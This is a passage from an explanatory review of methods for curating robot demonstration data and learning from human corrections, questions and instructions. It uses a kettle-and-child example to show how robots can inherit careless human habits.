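The first term is high when the collection contains many different actions, and the second is low when the situation makes the next action easy to predict. DemInf therefore favours demonstrations whose actions vary overall but are predictable in each situation. It compresses the camera images and actions into short lists of numbers, compares each moment with its nearest neighbours in the collection, and averages the result over the recording.

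The researchers tested DemInf on a real arm with two tasks, putting a pen in a cup and putting a dish in a rack. In half of the demonstrations, the operator deliberately dropped things, took a long path or moved jerkily. On the dish task, DemInf separated good from bad demonstrations as well as the human quality labels did. On both tasks, policies trained on the half that DemInf scored higher beat policies trained on a random half, over 15 trials each. On the pen task, however, training on all the demonstrations worked slightly better than filtering, perhaps because that task was harder and needed more data.

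Hejna and colleagues warn that DemInf can favour long pauses, because a robot that stands still is very predictable. A shared habit is predictable too. The contribution of a single action is roughly

$$\log_2 \frac{P(a \mid s)}{P(a)}.$$

Suppose turning towards the play area and turning away from it are equally common across the whole collection, but 95 percent of people carrying the kettle turn towards it. Each short trip then scores $\log_2(0.95/0.5) = 0.93$ bits at that point, and each long trip scores $\log_2(0.05/0.5) = -3.32$ bits. If the recordings are otherwise alike, DemInf will discard the ten long, careful trips first.

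### Keeping what leads to success

A demonstration can succeed and still teach a robot a poor method. Chen, Lessing and colleagues (2025), in *Curating Demonstrations using Online Experience*, give the example of someone who picks up a spoon by the edge of its head, which a robot is likely to drop. Their method, Demo-SCORE, finds such demonstrations by letting the robot try:

1. It trains a policy on all the demonstrations and saves copies at several stages of training.
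2. Each copy attempts the task, and someone or something records whether it succeeded.
3. Small networks learn to tell situations in successful attempts from those in failed ones. The method keeps the network that works best on attempts by the final copy.
4. That network scores every demonstration, and the method discards those that look too much like failures.

Fewer than 100 attempts can be enough to filter the demonstrations. In simulation and on real two-armed robots, policies trained on the filtered demonstrations succeeded 15 to 35 percentage points more often than policies trained on the full set.

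Agia, Sinha and colleagues (2025), in *CUPID*, try to trace each success or failure back to the demonstrations that caused it. They use influence functions, which estimate how a trained network would change if one training example counted slightly more. The score of a demonstration $\xi$ is

$$\Psi(\xi) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau}\left[\frac{R(\tau)}{H}\sum_{(s',a') \in \tau}\ \sum_{(s,a) \in \xi} \psi\big((s',a'),(s,a)\big)\right].$$

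Here $\tau$ is one of the robot's own attempts, $H$ is its length, and $R(\tau)$ is 1 for a success and −1 for a failure. The term $\psi$ estimates how much more likely the robot would be to take action $a'$ in situation $s'$ if the demonstrated action $a$ in situation $s$ had more weight in training. A demonstration scores well if giving it more weight would make the robot more likely to repeat what it did in successful attempts and less likely to repeat what it did in failed ones.

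One test on a real robot arm closely resembles the kettle example. The robot had to tuck a recycling bin under a receptacle. Two thirds of the demonstrations slid the bin, and the rest picked it up and repositioned it first. The researchers then made sliding unreliable by shifting the weight inside the bin, which the robot couldn't see. A robot trained on all the demonstrations slid the bin and failed every time.

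CUPID linked the failures to the sliding demonstrations, and the robot trained on the data it selected succeeded 84 to 88 percent of the time. DemInf rated the sturdier method as lower quality because people's movements varied more when they used it, and the robot trained on the data DemInf selected kept sliding. Demo-SCORE couldn't run because it had no successes to compare with the failures.

This supports the argument that consistency scores favor a common method even when a rarer one is better. It also shows that a score based on outcomes can favor a better method that most demonstrations don't use. But CUPID had two advantages it wouldn't have with the kettle, since sliding made the robot visibly fail and a third of the demonstrations already showed a better method.

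In the kettle example, the tea arrives every time. If every attempt the robot might make counts as a success, changing a demonstration's weight can't change the success rate, so every demonstration's true score is zero. A ranking based on 25 attempts, the number used in the real-robot tests, would then reflect only chance. Demo-SCORE again couldn't run, this time because there would be no failures.

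A real robot would sometimes fail for other reasons, which could make things worse. Suppose it has a 1 percent chance of dropping the kettle for each metre it walks, and the short route is four metres and the long one is eight. It would succeed on 96 percent of short trips and 92 percent of long ones. With enough attempts, a method that selects for success would come to favour the short route.

Both methods could counteract the habit if someone counted passing the child as a failure, just as engineers defined damage for the filter in OopsieVerse. CUPID could then favour the ten careful recordings in the second version of the example. The first version has no careful recordings, so CUPID could only choose which careless ones to keep.

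A more capable starting model may not solve the problem either. Agia and colleagues fine-tuned $\pi_0$, a large pretrained model, on data they had selected with CUPID for a small policy. $\pi_0$ also improved, so its broad training hadn't kept it from learning unreliable methods from the demonstrations.

### Labelling actions by what followed

Filters discard data, but a robot can also learn from poor attempts if it knows that they were poor. Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), in $\pi^*_{0.6}$, describe how the company Physical Intelligence does this with a vision-language-action model. The robot attempts a task, people label each attempt as a success or failure, and an expert may take over partway through to correct it. A second network learns to predict how many steps remain until success. It values a situation $o_t$ at $V(o_t)$, which is higher when fewer steps remain and very low when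 failure is likely. The advantage of an action is

$$A_t = \sum_{k=t}^{t+N-1} r_k + V(o_{t+N}) - V(o_t),$$

where each step costs one point and a failure costs a great many. A positive advantage means that the next $N$ steps went better than the network expected.

The company then trains the policy on all the data, good and bad, with each action labeled in text as "Advantage: positive" or "Advantage: negative". When the robot works, it gets the positive label as an instruction. This training more than doubled successes per hour at making espresso and folding varied laundry, and roughly halved the failure rate, compared with the same model before it learned from its own attempts.

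In another experiment, the method removed a specific fault. The researchers laid out a T-shirt in a way that often led the earlier policy to fold it incorrectly, and counted a fold as successful only if the collar was centred and facing up. After two rounds of 600 attempts, the robot succeeded 97 percent of the time, without corrections or new demonstrations.

This is good evidence that a robot can unlearn a fault that people have decided to count as a failure. It doesn't test whether a robot can unlearn a habit that all the demonstrators share, since the robot's wrong folds may not have come from them. The researchers also included the collar in their definition of success, so nobody had to infer from the demonstrations that it mattered.

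If the people labelling the kettle trips care only about whether the tea arrives, the same method strengthens the habit. Suppose the short route takes 10 steps and the long one takes 15. If 95 percent of trips use the short route, the network predicts an average of 10.25 steps. The short route then has an advantage of +0.25 and the long one has an advantage of −4.75, so the robot would learn to avoid going around the child.

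Expert corrections don't necessarily help, because the method labels all of them as positive. Amin and colleagues say this is reasonable if experts always correct the robot well. An expert with the same habit might take over when the robot hesitates near the play area and steer the robot straight through it.

Even if the labellers objected, the robot would still need to try the long route before it could learn that the route is better. The company's system discovers new behaviour mainly through human corrections and randomness in the policy, so a robot that had never seen anyone go around might take a long time to do it by accident.

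### Checking each recording as it is made

Companies can also try to prevent faults during collection, most simply with a fixed rule, such as the coffee-pouring operator's limit on consecutive mistakes or the Maniformer team's advice to reject inefficient paths. In the kettle example, a limit on path length would reject the careful trips unless whoever set the limit knew why the longer path was worth taking.

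Operators may improve faster if they immediately learn what they did wrong. Narayanan, Shahapurkar and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Loop in Teleoperation*, built a system at Siemens that reviews each recording as soon as it ends. A vision-language model compares the video with pictures from an expert's demonstration and estimates how far the task has progressed. Other software measures jerky motion, stalling, rapid opening and closing of the gripper, and movement near the robot's limits. A language model turns the results into advice, such as to grasp an object at its edge so that the other hand has room to take it.

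In a test with 100 recordings, the system caught 24 of 28 failures and wrongly flagged two successes. It took 43 seconds to respond, or about 20 seconds if it started analysing while the operator was still working, compared with 15 seconds for an expert reviewer.

Three beginners also used a humanoid robot to pass an object from one hand to the other and drop it in a bin. The one who got feedback succeeded in 87 percent of 30 attempts, compared with 67 and 53 percent for the other two. Three people are too few to say much about the effect of feedback. A successful attempt also had to have no more than three errors, and the system that gave the feedback seems to have counted them. Narayanan and colleagues didn't train policies on the recordings, so their study doesn't show whether robots learn better from demonstrations made with feedback.

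The system judges good work by reference pictures and thresholds taken from expert demonstrations. If the experts all walk through the play area, an operator who stops to look for the child may get a warning about stalling. The feedback could then teach that operator the experts' habit. The study didn't test this, but it would follow from using those experts as the reference.

### What the video filters remove

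Egocentric video needs more filtering than teleoperated recordings because software has to work out where the hands are. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *ACE-Ego-0*, describe a pipeline that turned six video collections into about 1,480 hours of training data. Most of its rules concern the quality of the tracking:

| What the filter checks | What it removes |
|---|---|
| Length | Clips under 4 or over 30 seconds |
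| Viewpoint | Clips with a clearly detected face, which suggests that someone else was filming |
| Description | Clips whose caption lacks a manipulation verb or an object to handle |
| Hand detection | Uncertain detections and hands tracked for fewer than 15 frames |
| Sudden jumps | Recordings with abnormally large position changes in more than 5 percent of frames |
| Movement | Recordings in which neither hand moves much, or the two hands move together implausibly |

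The test in the last row is the closest to a check on behaviour, but someone who cuts a melon with raw sausage on their hands would easily pass it. A 30-second clip is also unlikely to show both the sausage and the melon. The viewpoint rule might even remove evidence about safety, because a clip of a toddler looking up at the person with the kettle would show the toddler's face.

Li and colleagues also give less weight to hand positions that the software tracked poorly. Without this weighting, success on a set of simulated tabletop tasks fell from 72.8 to 69.2 percent. The weighting corrects tracking errors but doesn't address mistakes the people themselves made.

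Removing technically poor video helps. In an experiment reported in *Ego Guidance* (2026), researchers trained a model to predict what the camera would see next, using Ego4D, a large public video collection. They kept only clips with a steady camera and a clearly visible hand, which cut 3,976 hours to 975. Adding the unfiltered video made the robot policy worse than training on robot data alone, while adding the filtered video eventually made it better. Finer quality filters brought no further benefit. The test measured success on simulated tasks, so it doesn't show whether filtering changed how safely the robot worked.

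Some clips that fail these checks are still useful. In *Ego4WAM*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) remove recordings with unreliable hand positions, implausible motion or unstable camera tracking from the data that teaches actions, but they can keep the video to teach a model how scenes change. In one comparison, training first on 15,000 hours of video without action labels raised average success on a simulated benchmark from 3.2 to 9.5 percent. Well-filmed footage of a careless cook would pass the checks for both uses.

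Filtering cannot add a precaution missing from every recording, but new recordings might. In another experiment by Sun and colleagues, a real robot succeeded only 10 percent of the time at putting unfamiliar objects in a basket. Adding human demonstrations with those objects raised this to 60 percent, without any new robot demonstrations. If robots can learn routes from people as well as they learn to handle new objects, a company could pay people to record themselves carrying kettles around a play area instead of through it, but it would first have to notice that its recordings lacked this precaution.

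## What can a robot learn by asking or being corrected?

Even if no recording shows a precaution, someone in the home may be able to teach it to the robot. A parent who sees the robot heading through the play area with a kettle can answer a question, give an instruction or push the robot's arm aside. This helps because a parent who takes that route out of habit may still tell the robot to avoid it.

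The robot that allowed for habits still favoured "speed only" by 2 to 1 after five short trips. Suppose it asks which way to carry the kettle, and the parent tells it to go around the play area. Suppose also, for illustration, that parents who care about safety give this answer half the time and otherwise defend their usual route, while parents who care only about speed give it a tenth of the time, to sound responsible. The answer is five times as likely from a parent who cares about safety, so the odds become 2.5 to 1 in favour of "speed and safety".

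### Asking about what the demonstrator neglected

*Robots That Know What to Ask* describes a robot that works out which features of a task people may have neglected, such as a cup's distance from a laptop, then asks about them. With a separate $\beta$ for each feature, the probability of a movement $\xi$ is

$$P(\xi) \propto \exp\Big(\sum_i \beta_i\,\theta_i\,\phi_i(\xi)\Big),$$

where $\phi_i$ is the amount of feature $i$, $\theta_i$ is how much the person values it, and $\beta_i$ is how reliably they attend to it. Because $\beta_i$ and $\theta_i$ are multiplied together, an inattentive person who cares a lot can behave exactly like an attentive person who cares a little. A question can separate the two if it raises the person's attention without changing their values.

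The method has four steps:

1. The robot measures how much each feature varies across the first demonstrations. People usually keep a feature steady if they are attending to it.
2. It compares this variation with that of simulated demonstrators who pursued or ignored each feature, and picks the features that people most likely neglected. A language model first removes features that few people would care about, such as the distance to a fork.
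3. It names the neglected features, for example by saying "I am uncertain about how to handle distance to the laptop", and asks for more demonstrations.
4. It fits one objective to all the demonstrations. For the named features, it assumes a low $\beta_i$ in the first set and a high one in the second. For the other features, it assumes the reverse.

In a user study, 12 people guided a real robot arm by hand as it carried a mug. The researchers told them to keep the mug upright, close to the table, and away from people and the laptop. Before giving new demonstrations, people heard which feature the robot was unsure about, watched the robot's own attempt, or got no guidance. The researchers then used the learned objective to choose movements, and scored them on a scale where 1 is the gap between the worst and best available movements. The score rose by 0.021 when people heard which feature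 the robot was unsure about, but fell by 0.016 when they watched an attempt and by 0.018 when they got no guidance.

Much of this small gain came from the fourth step. Without the different $\beta_i$ values, the score fell by 0.017 even when people heard the explanation. When the researchers used those values in all three conditions, the differences were no longer statistically significant. But using the values is justified only if the robot knows what people were attending to, which it can learn by asking. People who heard the explanation mostly said they had emphasised the named feature, while those who watched the robot make an attempt often misjudged what it had failed to learn.

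The researchers always gave people the correct feature, so the study didn't test whether the robot would ask real people the right question. In simulation, its questions generally worked better than questions about randomly chosen features. But the method would probably mistake a strong habit for attention. A parent who carries the kettle along the same line every day keeps it at a very steady distance from the child, so the robot would assume the parent was paying attention to that distance and ask about something else.

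### Telling the robot what matters

An instruction can help a robot ignore irrelevant details of a demonstration. Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues (2025), in *Masked IRL*, had a language model read an instruction such as "Stay away from the laptop" and mark which parts of the robot's description of the scene mattered. They then trained the reward $r$ to minimise

$$L_{\text{IRL}} + \lambda \sum_j (1-m_j)\,\big|r(s^{(j)}) - r(s)\big|.$$

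The first term measures how poorly the reward explains the demonstrations. In the second, $m_j$ is 1 if the language model marked part $j$ as relevant and 0 otherwise, $s^{(j)}$ is the scene $s$ with part $j$ randomly altered, and $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty. For example, if only the laptop matters, moving the table shouldn't change the reward.

In simulations of a robot handing over a coffee mug, an earlier method that used language without these marks needed 4.7 times as many demonstrations to do about as well as the new one. On a real arm, the gap between the chosen movements and the best available ones was 45 percent smaller with the new method than with the earlier one.

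Hwang and colleagues also tested vague instructions such as "Stay away". They gave a language model the demonstration and the shortest path between the same two points, and asked it what the person might have meant by not taking the shortest path. The model's suggestions included the right instruction 76 percent of the time.

This wouldn't help with a parent who takes the shortest path past a child, because there is no departure from that path to explain. An incomplete instruction could make things worse. If the parent said "Bring the tea quickly" and the language model took this literally, it might mark the child's position as irrelevant, and training would teach the robot to ignore where the child is.

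### Pushing the robot's arm

People can also correct a robot by pushing its arm while it moves. Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018), in *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces*, describe a standard way to learn from a push:

$$\theta' = \theta - \alpha\big(\Phi(\xi_H) - \Phi(\xi_R)\big).$$

Here $\theta$ lists the penalty on each feature, $\Phi$ adds up the features along a path, $\xi_R$ is the robot's planned path, $\xi_H$ is the path after the push, and $\alpha$ sets how fast the robot learns. If someone pushes the arm down, the path's total height above the table falls, so the robot raises the penalty on height and stays lower in future.

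The method goes wrong when the person cares about something that isn't among the robot's features. For example, someone might push the robot's arm away from their body and happen to lower it slightly. A robot whose only feature is height would wrongly learn to keep its arm low.

Bobu and colleagues therefore check whether the push was an efficient way to change the features the robot knows about. Their program finds the smallest push $u^*$ that would have had the same effect on those features as the actual push $u$, and estimates

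$$\hat\beta = \frac{k}{2\,(\|u\|^2 - \|u^*\|^2)},$$

where $k$ is the number of dimensions of the push. Suppose the robot considers only height, and someone pushes with 3 units of force downwards and 4 sideways. Pushing down with 3 units would have been enough, so the difference in the formula is $25 - 9 = 16$. If the sideways force were only 1 unit, the difference would be $10 - 9 = 1$, and $\hat\beta$ would be 16 times as high. When $\hat\beta$ is low, the person probably meant something else, and the robot changes its objective less.

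In a study with 12 people, this method worked about as well as the standard one when the robot had the relevant feature, and significantly better when it didn't. People also noticed fewer unwanted changes. But *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (2020) acknowledges that the robot doesn't learn from this method what the person wanted. A robot with no feature for distance to a child might disregard a parent's push and pass close to the child again the next day. It would be safer for the robot to ask about a push it can't explain.

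Even when a robot has the right features, a push can be ambiguous because it changes several of them at once. *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning* (Ngui, McBeth and Amato, 2026) suggests replaying the robot's movement in virtual or augmented reality while the person rearranges the scene until the movement is acceptable. In one test, a cup stood next to a laptop that the robot was supposed to avoid. When the arm was corrected, none of the tested models could learn that only the laptop mattered, but one learned this when the laptop was moved. A parent could similarly drag the play area out of the robot's path. But Ngui and colleagues made all the corrections themselves, so it isn't clear how well residents would do this.

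### When people step in

The timing of a correction may also show what a person wants. Wang, Wang and Fitzgerald (2026), in *Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing*, analysed 3,585 corrections by 120 people supervising a robot arm that put shapes into matching holes. For each possible goal, their program estimated when people would be likely to intervene. It combined this estimate with where a person first grasped the gripper and which way they began to push it.

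For corrections in the first 90 percent of the robot's path, the timing of the correction helped the program infer the goal before the person had finished. Timing didn't help once the person let go, because people usually released the gripper close to the goal. When the researchers also included later corrections, using timing made the program worse at inferring the goal before the person finished.

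Many people did intervene very late. Wang and Fitzgerald (2026), in *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences*, kept only the 876 corrections made in the first 90 percent of the robot's planned movement. This suggests that about three quarters of all corrections came in the last tenth. A model based on the assumption that people liked the robot's behaviour less and less until they intervened could predict when they would intervene to within about a second. The corrected movements were particularly useful for inferring the goal. Combining that assumption with the corrected movements worked well for both predicting the timing and inferring the goal, even with people who weren't in the training data. Neither study used timing to improve a robot's behaviour.

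### Answers and corrections are biased too

People's corrections depend partly on what they expect from the robot. In *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), 60 people supervised a robot that would succeed without help in either 25 or 75 percent of trials.

| Without help, the robot would succeed in | 25% of trials | 75% of trials |
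|---|---|---|
| Failures that people didn't correct | 11.3% | 2.8% |
| Successes that people corrected unnecessarily | 2.0% | 9.8% |

The researchers suggest that people gave the worse robot the benefit of the doubt and expected more of the better one. When the robots took ordinary, efficient paths, people typically stopped the worse one with less than 5 percent of its path left, compared with 14 percent for the better one. With a kettle, a stop that late could come after the robot has passed the child. So a robot shouldn't treat a lack of correction as approval, especially from a parent who takes the same route.

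People's answers can also be wrong. Far more cooks in Raleigh said they had washed their hands than the cameras showed. Asking people why they do something may not help either. *Free will debates* describes an experiment in which people chose the more attractive of two faces. The experimenters then secretly switched the faces, and people who didn't notice made up reasons for a choice they hadn't made. A parent might likewise invent a good reason for a route they take out of habit.

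A robot might learn more by asking someone else in the household. *The role of metacognition in human social interactions* cites evidence that people recognise the causes of others' behaviour more accurately than the causes of their own. However, *Plans, Habits, and Theory of Mind* suggests that people may also underestimate how often others act out of habit, though it notes that this still needs testing.

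A robot can allow for these biases by giving some answers more weight than others. In the invented numbers above, a parent who cares about both speed and safety defends the short route half the time, and one who cares only about speed defends it 90 percent of the time. Defending the route favours "speed only" by just 1.8 to 1, while telling the robot to go around favours "speed and safety" by 5 to 1. An answer that contradicts the person's usual behaviour can therefore be stronger evidence than one that justifies it.

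### Combining sources that disagree

Biased sources can still correct each other if they are biased in different ways. But the robot can't simply multiply their probabilities if its model of one source is wrong. For example, a robot using the standard Boltzmann-rational model favoured "speed only" by 8,700 to 1 after five short trips. If the parent then told it to go around, it would still favour "speed only" by about 1,700 to 1.

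Krasheninnikov, Shah and van Hoof (2021), in *Combining reward information from multiple sources*, illustrate this problem with Alice, who says she wants avocado toast but almost always eats cake. They recommend that the robot become less certain about what a person wants when two sources of information conflict this strongly. Their method keeps a range of objectives that lead to behaviour between what the objectives inferred from the two sources would produce. They prove that, judged by Alice's true objective, acting on any objective in this range is no worse than acting on the worse of those two.

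They tested this in a small simulated kitchen where the robot could make flour into dough, then dough into cake or toast. When the sources disagreed about cake and toast, the robot was supposed to make the dough and stop, since the person might want either food. It sometimes did nothing instead. They didn't test whether it could then ask a useful question. In the kettle example, a robot could similarly boil the water, leave the kettle on the counter and ask what to do next.

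Krasheninnikov and colleagues acknowledge that the method may fail when both sources agree on something undesirable. If a parent always carries the kettle past the child and says this is fine, combining the behavior with the statement will make the robot more confident that it should do the same.

The evidence supports combining sources in some narrower cases. Explanations, instructions and the timing of corrections each helped a robot or program better infer what people wanted in at least one setting. But the researchers had told people what to aim for or had simulated their preferences, so these tests don't show whether a second source can correct an unsafe practice that someone sincerely defends.

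### Who can answer, and at what cost?

Questions take up the resident's time. In the study of explanations, the robot asked for three new demonstrations of about 17 seconds each, so answering a question took about 50 seconds even when the person was already standing beside the robot. The explanations didn't significantly reduce people's workload. Five of the 12 participants preferred them, five preferred watching the robot's attempt, and two preferred no guidance.

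Suppose a robot has a 10 percent chance of putting the mugs in the wrong cupboard, and the resident would then spend 20 seconds finding them. Asking where they go would save an average of two seconds per load of dishes, so a 50-second question would save time overall only after 25 loads. A question that might prevent a scald is worth far more. Krasheninnikov and colleagues speculate that future methods will also have to stop a robot from asking questions at the wrong time, such as asking about wall paint while it is supposed to be baking a cake.

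The robot usually can't question the people in its training videos. The person filmed with the kettle may have sold the clip through a data company months earlier, leaving the robot no way to contact them. Even if it could, they might not remember why they took the short route. The resident can tell the robot what they want in their own home, but not whether the stranger in the video made a mistake.

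A data company's app could ask people as they upload a video, while they still remember it, whether they did anything by mistake and whether a robot should do any of it differently. Someone who absent-mindedly put sugar in a guest's tea might mention it then, but someone who always walks past the child might not think there was anything to report.
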